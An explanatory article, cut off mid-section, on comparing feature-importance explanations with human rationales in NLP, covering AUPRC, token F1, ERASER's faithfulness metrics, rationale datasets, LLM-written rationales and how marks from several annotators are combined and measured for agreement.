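# Comparing feature-importance explanations with human rationales: AUPRC, token-level F1 and what they cannot measure

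## What is compared: importance scores and human rationales

A feature-importance explanation scores each word of a text by how much it mattered to a model's prediction. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often check such explanations against human judgment. Annotators mark the words they regard as evidence for the right answer, and the researchers measure how well the words with high scores match the marked words, usually with token-level F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

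The models are mostly text classifiers, which assign a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" for a social media post. A classifier learns from texts that are already labelled. For a new text, it typically computes a probability for each label and predicts the most probable one. Each explanation discussed here covers a single text, such as why a particular review was classified as positive, rather than what makes reviews positive in general.

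This section and those that follow use an invented review, "A slow start , but the ending is truly moving", labeled positive. It has ten tokens. A token is the unit of comparison, usually a word, but the comma is also a token. Many models split words into smaller pieces, whose scores must be merged before they can be compared with whole words. The table gives each token's importance score, along with a 1 if an annotator marked the token as evidence for the label and a 0 if not.

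| Token | Importance score | Marked by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0 |
| start | 0.10 | 0 |
| , | 0.01 | 0 |
| but | 0.15 | 0 |
| the | 0.05 | 0 |
| ending | 0.08 | 1 |
| is | 0.04 | 0 |
| truly | 0.22 | 1 |
| moving | 0.50 | 1 |

The annotator marked "moving", which also has the highest score. But "slow" has the second-highest score and no mark, while "ending" has a mark and only the sixth-highest score. Part of the mismatch arises because these scores are unsigned, so they give the size of a word's effect but not its direction. The word "slow" plausibly pushes a sentiment classifier towards "negative", and a strong effect in that direction still produces a large unsigned score. An annotator looking for evidence that the review is positive has no reason to mark "slow".

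### Where importance scores come from

There are many methods for producing importance scores, and four of them come up again and again.

Gradient methods give a token a higher score when slightly changing the numbers that represent it inside the model changes the predicted probability more sharply.

Many neural networks compute attention weights as part of making a prediction. These weights set how much each token's internal representation contributes to the next stage of the computation, and researchers use them as importance scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses either the weights attached to a special classification token at the start of the input or the average of the weights over all positions. By the time the network applies these weights, each token's representation already contains information from its neighbours,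 so a large weight at the position of "ending" may also reflect the words around it.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the text and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear formula, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. Scores can be positive or negative, so a word can count for or against a label. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting" received a high score, although it has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

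SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the prediction expected when none of the words are known, then reveal the words one at a time and record how much each one shifts the prediction. A word's score is its average shift over all possible orders. Averaging is needed because a word's effect can depend on which words have already been revealed. For example, "truly" may barely shift the prediction until "moving" is revealed for it to strengthen. The starting value plus all the scores equals the model's output for the text. Ten tokens allow 3,628,800 orders, so in practice the software estimates the scores.

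These procedures measure different things and may rank the words of a text differently, even for the same model and prediction.

### What people mark

The human side of the comparison is the rationale, a part of the input that supports the label. The NLP literature also uses the word more broadly. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes extractive rationales, which are text lifted from the input, from abstractive ones, which are newly written justifications. Only extractive rationales can be compared token by token. Papers also use "rationale" both for what a person marked and for what a model or an explanation method picked out. The person's version is the reference rationale when it serves as the correct answer in a comparison (many papers call it the "ground-truth" rationale). In the example, it is the set {ending, truly, moving}.

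Software usually stores a reference rationale as a binary mask, a string with a 1 for every token in the rationale and a 0 for every other token. The mask for the example sentence is 0000001011. It doesn't record how important each token is, so "moving" and "ending" both get a 1 even if the annotator thought "moving" mattered far more.

So the comparison is between ten graded numbers on one side and ten yes-or-no marks on the other. The simplest way to bring them together is a cut-off, a rule such as "keep the top k tokens" that turns the scores into a selection. Two quantities then describe how the selection relates to the reference rationale:

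precision = selected tokens that are in the reference rationale ÷ all selected tokens

recall = selected tokens that are in the reference rationale ÷ all tokens in the reference rationale

Precision falls when the selection includes words that the annotator did not mark, and recall falls when it misses words that the annotator marked. Selecting the entire text guarantees perfect recall but usually gives low precision, so neither number means much by itself. Token-level F1 combines the two at a single score cut-off, while AUPRC summarizes them across all cut-offs.

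Plausibility and faithfulness are the standard terms for two properties of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, LIME's finding about "Posting" would look odd to any annotator, even if it accurately described the newsgroup classifier. Comparing explanations with human rationales tests plausibility, and a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it under that heading.

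### From training aid to benchmark

Rationales came into NLP as a way to train better classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reasoned that someone who labels a review has to find the evidence anyway, so highlighting it should take little extra effort. One of them highlighted the phrases that supported each review's known verdict in 1,800 film reviews, with an average of between eight and nine phrases per review. The team then made "contrast examples", copies of a review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and also trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

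Zaidan and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on parts of the reviews. It did markedly worse when they removed the highlighted phrases, and worse still when they kept only those phrases. The annotator had evidently marked much of the useful evidence, but plenty remained in the unmarked text.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model that selects its own rationales. A "generator" produces a binary mask over the input words, and an "encoder" makes the prediction from the selected words alone. The two are trained together with a loss that penalises prediction errors, each selected word, and each switch between selected and unselected words. The penalty on switches favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Training uses no human rationales. Human annotations serve only to check the model's selections afterwards, as they do in the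 comparisons discussed here.

For that check Lei and colleagues used beer reviews, about a thousand of which already had annotations marking the sentences about each aspect of the beer, such as appearance or smell. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected were in sentences about appearance. An attention-based model reached 81% while selecting about the same share of the text. These precision figures are rather generous because the annotations covered whole sentences while the model selected single words, so any word in the right sentence, even "the", counted as correct.

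By the end of the 2010s, many groups were extracting rationales, but each used its own data and metrics, so it was hard to tell whether anyone was making progress. In *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced a shared benchmark modeled on GLUE, a collection of tasks that had given language-understanding research a standard way to compare models. They put seven existing datasets, for tasks ranging from judging film reviews to checking claims against source texts, into one format of inputs, labels and human rationales. They also paid for new annotations for some of the datasets. They published the benchmark at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020.

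ERASER came with a set of metrics. For agreement with people, it has token-level F1 and IOU F1, which looks for overlapping stretches of text, where a method makes a definite selection. Where a method gives graded scores, it has AUPRC. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that make no direct comparison with human marks. Write p for the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Then:

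comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the selected tokens)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(selected tokens alone)

Comprehensiveness derives from the contrast examples of 2007. If the selected tokens drove the prediction, deleting them should lower its probability, so a high value is good. A negative value means the probability rose instead. Sufficiency tests whether the selected tokens are enough to support the prediction. If they are, the probability should hardly change when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good. The name is easy to misread, because a high sufficiency score means the selected tokens are not sufficient.

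Both formulas need a definite selection of tokens, so graded scores again require a cut-off. One option in ERASER is to keep as many tokens as the average human rationale in the dataset contains, which means the annotators still influence how many tokens are selected, though not which ones. The other option avoids a single cut-off by applying the formulas to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

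The ERASER paper uses "comprehensiveness" as the name of a metric, but it also calls a human rationale "comprehensive" if it marks all the evidence for a label rather than just enough of it. Calling such a rationale "exhaustive" avoids confusion with the metric.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote, "We do not claim that these are necessarily the best metrics", and hoped the benchmark would prompt work on better ones. They preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board" because they did not want to rank any one metric above the rest. They released the test sets publicly, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

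The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still presents token-level F1 and AUPRC as standard measures of plausibility, and Muscato and colleagues report that evaluation in explainable hate speech detection commonly follows ERASER. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) goes further than ERASER's designers wanted to by reporting one overall performance score, which adds token-level F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency. A method can therefore offset poor faithfulness by agreeing more closely with the annotators, and readers cannot tell this from the total.

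## Choosing or collecting the reference rationales

Most labelled datasets lack human rationales, so researchers making this comparison either choose a dataset that has them or collect new ones. Where the rationales come from matters because token-level F1 and AUPRC both count every marked token as right and every unmarked token as wrong.

### Where the marks come from

The most direct method is to have annotators mark words while they label a text. For *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words and phrases that supported their choice.

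Other teams collect rationales for texts that already have labels. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) uses Hindi, Telugu and English posts from earlier hate speech competitions. Three annotators marked the words in each post that explained its label, which someone else had chosen.

Researchers can also repurpose annotations that people made for another reason. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators rated the sentiment of each grammatical phrase in short snippets from film reviews. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used a simple algorithm to turn these ratings into rationales made up of the phrases with strong sentiment. The original annotators did not have to say which words justified the label of the whole snippet. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, pairs claims with text from Wikipedia, and the sentences that support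 or refute a claim serve as its rationale.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) repurposed a dataset in which every name has a tag such as "person" or "location". They created a new task, predicting whether a sentence mentions a person, and used the tokens tagged "person" as the rationale. Such a reference is hard to dispute because the name is what makes the label true, but few classification tasks have evidence this clear-cut.

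Where nobody has marked anything, some researchers now have a language model write the rationales.

### The main datasets

The table covers the seven ERASER datasets, two others that Carton and colleagues analysed, and three hate speech datasets. The figures come from Carton and colleagues for the datasets they studied, and from DeYoung and colleagues for CoS-E, BoolQ and Evidence Inference. The last column shows whether the rationales are meant to be exhaustive. Dashes mark missing information.

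| Dataset | Task | Texts | Average length in words | Unit marked | Share of text marked | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Sentiment of film reviews | 2,000 | 774 | Phrase | 11% | Test reviews only |
| SST | Sentiment of review snippets | 9,620 | 19 | Phrase | 35% | Yes |
| WikiAttack | Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 115,859, of which 1,049 have rationales | 52 | Word | 19% | Yes |
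| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 568,939 | 21 | Word | 25% | Yes |
| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple-choice questions | 10,917 | 28 | Word | – | Yes |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 32,091 | 322 | Sentence | 23% | Yes |
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 76,051 | 321 | Sentence | 24% | Disputed |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | 10,671 | 3,583 | Sentence | – | Part of the test set |
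| Evidence Inference | Results of medical trials | 9,889 | 4,761 | Sentence | – | Part of the validation and test sets |
| HateXplain | Hate speech in English | 20,148 | – | Phrase | 19% | – |
| HateBRXplain | Offensive comments in Brazilian Portuguese | 7,000, of which 3,500 have rationales | – | Phrase | – | – |
| X-MuTeST | Hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English | 16,830 | 6 (Telugu) to 19 (Hindi and English) | Word | – | – |

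Papers do not always agree on these figures. ERASER lists 110,190 examples for its version of FEVER and 944,816 for e-SNLI. For SST, Kamp and colleagues followed the same procedure as Carton and colleagues but report that 46% of tokens belong to the rationale, compared with 35% in the table. A paper should therefore give the figures for the exact version it used.

Much of the recent work on collecting rationales has been on hate speech and in languages other than English. *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) introduced the first Portuguese hate speech dataset with marked spans of text, using Instagram comments. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists similar resources for Vietnamese, Persian, and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada. There are also a few datasets for specialist fields. INAS, one of the two datasets in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable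 Self-Training*, contains 954 titles and abstracts from research on invasive species, 750 of them with marked evidence for the hypothesis each paper addresses.

### When the marks leave evidence out

An annotator who only has to justify a label can stop at the first good reason. In the invented review, the annotator marked "ending", "truly" and "moving". An explanation method that selects "truly" and "moving" therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. If the annotator had stopped after marking "moving", the same selection would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, even though neither the model nor the explanation had changed. The precision of a method that selected only "truly" would fall from 1 to 0.

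When rationales are not exhaustive, some of the apparent errors that lower precision are real evidence that the annotator skipped. Recall becomes noisy because it depends on which evidence the annotator happened to choose. DeYoung and colleagues make the same point about ERASER, where only the datasets with exhaustive rationales let recall directly measure how much of the evidence a method finds.

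Long texts are especially prone to incomplete marking, since a reviewer can give the same verdict many times. The original instructions for Movie Reviews did not ask for all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for fuller marks on the test reviews but kept the old marks on the training reviews. A model that learns to select rationales from the training reviews therefore learns from sparser marks than those in the test set.

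It isn't always clear whether a dataset's rationales are exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER among the datasets whose rationales are "more or less" exhaustive by default. Carton and colleagues disagree, because each FEVER rationale is a single unbroken passage and other relevant sentences may lie elsewhere in the text. Carton and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since an annotator can find one passage that settles a claim without finding every passage that bears on it.

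Even annotators who are asked to mark all the evidence can miss some. The WikiAttack annotators were asked to mark every personal attack, but in one comment containing two attacks, the rationale covers only one. When Carton and colleagues removed the marked words, the model's probability for "attack" fell by just 0.001, presumably because the unmarked attack was enough for the prediction. An explanation that highlighted the unmarked attack would have lost precision because the rationale omits it.

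### Words, phrases and sentences

The unit of annotation determines how much text a method must select to score well. A FEVER rationale averages 54 words. A method might select only the word that decides whether a claim is true, such as the year for a claim about when an album came out. If that word is in a marked passage of 54 words, precision is 1 but recall is only 1/54, or about 0.02, so F1 is about 0.04. A method that selected the whole passage would get an F1 of 1 without distinguishing the year from the words around it.

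Sentence-level marks also cause a problem for AUPRC. To get a perfect score, a method must rank every word of the marked sentences, including "the" and "of", above every word elsewhere in the text. An explanation that gives function words low scores can't do this, however well it identifies the important content.

Sentence-level marks can inflate a method's score because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, as in the beer reviews used by Lei and colleagues. It is fairer to sum or average the method's importance scores within each sentence and then compare whole sentences. This discards the word-level detail in the method's scores, but the human marks have no such detail to compare it with.

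Phrase-level marks cause a milder mismatch. An annotator who highlights "one of the best films of the year" marks eight words, while an importance method may give nearly all the weight to "best". The best references for word-level explanations come from annotators who judged each word separately.

### Labels with little or no evidence to mark

Some labels are true because something is missing from the text, so no particular words prove them. For example, a polite comment is labelled as a non-attack because it contains no attack. In WikiAttack, where annotators highlighted only attacks, rationales cover 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and less than 5% of the words in other comments.

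In e-SNLI, each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. Rationales cover close to 40% of the tokens for entailment but only 16% for neutral. The annotation rules probably account for part of this gap. For neutral examples, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis. For entailment they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one in each sentence.

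These differences make an overall average hard to interpret. A method that selects tokens at random has an expected precision equal to the share of the input's tokens that are in the rationale. A precision of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for neutral pairs and below chance for entailment pairs. If one study has more neutral pairs than another, its average may differ for that reason alone. Reporting scores separately for each label avoids this problem.

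Some datasets mark no evidence for one of their labels. Rehman and colleagues give every word in a non-hateful post a 0, including 3,978 of the 6,004 posts in their Hindi data. Salles and colleagues provide rationales only for the offensive half of their comments. When the reference rationale is empty, recall requires dividing by zero, and any token a method selects counts as an error. But a classifier still uses the words of a harmless post to predict "not hate", and an explanation method gives those words importance scores.

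Researchers often drop such texts from the evaluation. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) exclude the normal posts in HateXplain, arguing that content moderators mainly need explanations for flagged posts. That is sensible for many uses, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well a method explains why a system let a post through, which a moderator would want to know after the system missed something hateful.

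### How instructions and annotators change the marks

Different people and different instructions produce different rationales, even when the dataset, unit and labels are fixed. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose 100 texts from SST-2, a version of SST with positive and negative labels, and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with correct and unambiguous labels. Three workers annotated each text. They saw it with its correct answer, gave each word a 1 if it was important for that answer and a 0 otherwise, and had to give at least one word a 1.

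Chiang and Lee first varied the approval rate (the percentage of past tasks that clients had accepted) that Mechanical Turk workers needed to take part. When workers needed a rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marks, even though the instructions warned that the researchers would reject these. With a minimum of 95%, about 1.7% had no marks. But some workers at every level did poor work. Some marked only the first word of each text, and others marked scattered function words and punctuation. Even some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification consistently did bad work. Chiang and Lee eventually set ten trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand.

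They used these workers to compare seven sets of instructions. Four were vague and differed only in wording, with workers asked to mark "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more combined a vague instruction with sample annotations, which marked as few words as possible in one set and complete phrases in the other. The last was precise, with workers asked to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

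They then trained a classifier on SST-2 and compared five explanation methods with each set of marks. For each text, they kept as many top-scoring words as the three workers had marked on average, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They took the highest of the three workers' kappas and averaged these over all texts. The table shows the SST-2 results for two of the methods: the basic gradient method ("Gradient") and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text.

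| Instruction | Share of words marked | Function words among the marks | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words that are critical | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts that are critical | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
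| Samples with few words | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Samples with whole phrases | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The share of marked words more than doubles from the removal instruction to the whole-phrase samples. Gradient's score barely changes, but Integrated Gradients scores higher when workers mark fewer words. A researcher who used the removal instruction would conclude that Integrated Gradients agrees best with people, while one who used the whole-phrase samples would rank the same explanations below those of the basic gradient method. With only 100 texts, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 may be noise, but a swing from 0.05 ahead to 0.07 behind is harder to dismiss.

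Chiang and Lee also suggest that an instruction can favour a method that works in a similar way. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the model's output changes, which is similar to what the removal instruction asks people to imagine. Occlusion reached its best score, 0.34, with that instruction, but it scored the same with "parts that support", so the evidence that the removal instruction favours occlusion is weak.

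The removal instruction also produced the most consistent marks on SST-2, while sample annotations did not improve consistency. Most of the SST-2 patterns did not appear in CoS-E, which has shorter texts and less subjective answers, but the share of text that workers marked there still ranged from 20% to 43%.

These details are often missing from published datasets. When Chiang and Lee reviewed ERASER, they found that DeYoung and colleagues had described the workers for the three datasets they annotated themselves but had not given the detailed instructions. For the other four datasets the instructions were available, but there was little or no information about who the workers were.

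Smaller teams often don't use crowdworkers. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports that participants recruited online struggled to open the right link and to understand every part of the task. After several attempts, the team trained two students and one of the authors in person, and these three annotated 104 samples. Rehman and colleagues used trained annotators from the start. The first rounds were too inconsistent, so they held more guidance sessions and had the annotators redo the work. Agreement rose, but annotations made after this much coaching partly reflect the coaching, and are closer to an application of written guidelines than to what readers would pick out unprompted.

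### Rationales written by language models

Training an explanation method on rationales takes thousands of marked texts, which is expensive with human annotators. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) used a language model for most of the marking. The paper trains ExpNet, a small neural network, to turn a classifier's attention weights into importance scores. Of the three tasks it learns from, only HateXplain already had human rationales, while SST-2 and CoLA (a collection of sentences for judging grammar) had none at the word level.

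Mihaila first tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on HateXplain, which has human rationales to compare against. The models predicted labels and highlighted the supporting words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) was the most reliable. Mihaila then put together 30 hand-marked examples each for SST-2 and CoLA and used them to refine the prompts. The best of seven prompts reached a micro-F1 (F1 computed over the pooled tokens of all texts) of 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA.

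Claude then annotated the training texts. Mihaila kept a text only if Claude's predicted label matched the dataset's label, and removed some incoherent results after spot checks. This left 5,971 training texts for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA. The label filter can't detect cases where Claude predicted the right label but marked the wrong words as the rationale.

The SST-2 figures show how large that remaining error might be. Precision was 0.58 and recall 0.77, so people had not marked 42% of the words Claude marked, and Claude missed 23% of the words people had marked. If a researcher used marks of this quality as the reference, an explanation that matched the human marks perfectly would have an F1 of 0.66, because swapping the two sides of a comparison doesn't change F1. An explanation that marked too many words in the same way Claude did could score higher while agreeing less well with people.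 Random mistakes would mostly lower every method's score, but a consistent bias like this can change which method scores highest.

The estimates are not very reliable. The paper's appendix describes no hand-marked examples for developing the SST-2 and CoLA prompts beyond the two sets of 30, and picking the best of seven prompts tends to overstate the winner's performance. Scores also depend on the model used; in the paper's summary table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an F1 of 0.81 on CoLA, compared with 0.63 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

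Mihaila tested ExpNet on each of three tasks after training it on the other two. Its token-level F1 was 0.398 on SST-2 (compared with 0.350 for the best established method), 0.468 on CoLA (compared with 0.356) and 0.473 on HateXplain (compared with 0.396). The HateXplain result is the most convincing, because ExpNet was trained only on Claude's rationales for SST-2 and CoLA but tested against human rationales. Rationales with a fair number of errors can evidently still be useful for training.

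The other two results are harder to judge, because the paper gives two different accounts of how the test references were made. The main text says that two people independently annotated the test sets. The appendix says that two people verified a subset of rationales that the language model had written, 195 for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA, though the test sets contain 436 and 161 texts. People who check a finished rationale are likely to accept borderline choices they wouldn't have made themselves, and they will agree with each other more often than people who start from an unmarked text.

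The CoLA comparison has a further problem. To turn the established methods' scores into selections, Mihaila kept as many words as the average rationale in the training split contained. For CoLA, where Claude had written the training rationales, this average was 15, and the paper does not explain why it is so high. Many CoLA sentences are evidently no longer than that, because several methods had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.21, which means they selected practically every word. This gives an F1 of about 0.35, roughly what all the established methods scored. ExpNet used its own cut-off and avoided the problem, so much of its lead on CoLA probably comes from the difference in cut-offs. On a ranking metric that needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on both CoLA and HateXplain.

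*LIME-LLM*, which Mihaila also co-wrote, separates the two uses more clearly. Mihaila and colleagues used rationales from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only to develop their prompts, and tested on 50 human-annotated texts per dataset. These test sets are small, but a language model's mistakes can't directly enter their reference rationales.

That separation matters more as explanation methods start to use language models. LIME-LLM has Claude rewrite parts of a text to see how the classifier reacts, and the method in *X-MuTeST* adds words chosen by Meta's Llama 3.1 to its own selection. If a similar model had also written the references, both could contain the same mistakes, and the score would count them as agreement. Rehman and colleagues give a Hindi example that translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The human annotator marked the expressions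 for feeling offended, dogs and barking. Three language models, including Llama 3.1, marked "dogs" but missed the other two. If any of these models had supplied the reference, an explanation that marked all three expressions would lose precision for the two the model missed.

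## Combining annotators who mark different words

Token-level F1 and AUPRC each compare an explanation with one reference rationale, but many datasets have two or three annotators per text. When annotators mark different words, researchers have to combine the marks into one rationale, and the same explanation can score quite differently depending on how they do it.

Suppose two more people annotate the invented review. Annotator 1 marked "ending", "truly" and "moving". Annotator 2 marks only "ending" and "moving". Annotator 3 marks "truly", "moving" and "but", because "but" signals the turn from criticism to praise.

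### From several masks to one reference

A majority vote keeps the tokens that more than half of the annotators marked. The union keeps every token that anyone marked, and the intersection keeps only the tokens that everyone marked. Researchers can also use a graded reference, which scores each token by the share of annotators who marked it.

| Token | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority | Union | Intersection | Graded |
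|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| ending | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| truly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| moving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

An explanation that keeps the three highest-scoring tokens selects "moving", "slow" and "truly". Its token F1 is twice the number of tokens it shares with the reference, divided by the combined size of the selection and the reference. It shares two tokens with the majority reference, which also contains three, so its F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.67. The next table compares this explanation with one that selects only "moving".

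| Reference | F1 of "moving", "slow", "truly" | F1 of "moving" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Union | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Intersection | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Each annotator in turn, then averaged | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The three-word selection scores higher under majority vote and union, but the single word gets a perfect score under intersection. When the masks are not merged (last row), the two explanations nearly tie. Chiang and Lee instead kept the highest of the three annotators' scores, so an explanation scores well if it matches any one of them.

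One careless annotator can ruin a union or an intersection. Marking the whole text turns the union into the whole text, and marking only the first word can empty the intersection. A majority vote among three people withstands either mistake. But it treats each token separately, so the resulting rationale may make no sense as a whole. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, discuss the sentence "He's not too bad". If one annotator marks "not" and "bad", another marks "too" and "bad", and a third marks only "bad", the majority vote keeps only "bad", which suggests the opposite label.

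With two annotators, "majority" is ambiguous. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) keeps a token if at least 50% of the available annotators marked it. With two annotators, one mark is enough, so this rule gives the union of their rationales, while requiring more than 50% would give the intersection. HateXplain has two rationales for some posts and three for others, so the "at least 50%" rule takes the union on posts with two and a true majority on posts with three.

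Graded references keep more information, but the grades measure how many people chose a word, not how important any of them thought it was. *HateXplain* describes one way to use them in training, which is to average the masks and pass the averages through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1. In the example, this gives "moving" a weight of 0.19 and each unmarked word 0.07. Dividing the averages by a temperature of 0.2 before the softmax sharpens this small contrast, raising "moving" to 0.69 and lowering each unmarked word to less than 0.01.

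### Measuring how far annotators agree

Annotators 2 and 3 give the same mark to seven of the ten tokens, but mostly because both leave most of the review unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator 2 marks 20% of the tokens and annotator 3 marks 30%. If they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on 62% of tokens (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7). Their observed agreement is 70%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

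Cohen's kappa handles two annotators at a time. Rehman and colleagues report it for each pair of their three annotators and use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, for all three together. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped some texts:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Three annotators form three pairs, so the ten tokens give 30 comparisons. Six of these are disagreements, two each for "but", "ending" and "truly", so the observed disagreement is 0.20. The annotators assigned eight 1s and twenty-two 0s in total. Two of these labels drawn at random differ with probability 0.40, so alpha is about 0.51.

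Other teams measure overlap between annotators directly. *MFTCXplain* compares two annotators' rationales for its Portuguese tweets using F1 and Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens both marked divided by the number either marked). The other languages had one annotator each, so there was no agreement to measure.

DeYoung and colleagues report kappa and F1 for ERASER. They had no second set of exhaustive marks for Evidence Inference, which medical doctors annotated.

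| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per document | Documents | Each person's marks compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 3 | 199 | Majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 2 | 100 | Existing rationale |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 2 | 99 | Existing rationale |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 2 | 96 | Majority |
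| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 3 | 9,807 | Majority |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 2 | 24 | Existing rationale |

For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues score each annotator against a majority that includes that annotator's own marks, which inflates the agreement figures. In the invented review, the three annotators have an average F1 of 0.82 against their majority, but only 0.62 against one another. Anyone who uses the inflated figures as a ceiling for explanation methods would set that ceiling too high.

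The Movie Reviews row also suggests that DeYoung and colleagues took a "majority" of two annotators to mean both, leaving out words that only one marked. Each annotator would then have marked everything in the reference, so recall should be close to 1 while precision could be much lower, which is the pattern in the table. With the union as the reference, precision would have been close to 1 instead.

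For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team annotated some of the texts and compared their marks with the existing rationales. This avoids the inflation, but FEVER's agreement score of 0.871 comes from only 24 documents. FEVER annotators also choose whole sentences, so they can't disagree about individual words within a sentence.

Annotators of hate speech tend to agree less. For HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the rationales and 0.42 for the labels. For HateBRXplain, they report 0.62 for the rationales and 0.75 for the labels. The HateXplain annotators agreed slightly more about the words than about whether a post was hateful, offensive or normal.

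It is not always clear what a published alpha measures. *HateXplain* reports 0.46 in its description of how annotators chose labels and target groups, but Mihaila lists the same 0.46 as agreement on rationales. Mihaila's own alphas are 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. If the annotators were only checking Claude's marks, as the paper's appendix indicates, these values are probably too high.

### How the choice of reference affects published results

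Muscato and colleagues examined what happens when researchers do not reduce annotator disagreement to a majority vote. They used English and Portuguese versions of the language model BERT and two datasets, HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain has two expert annotators per comment.

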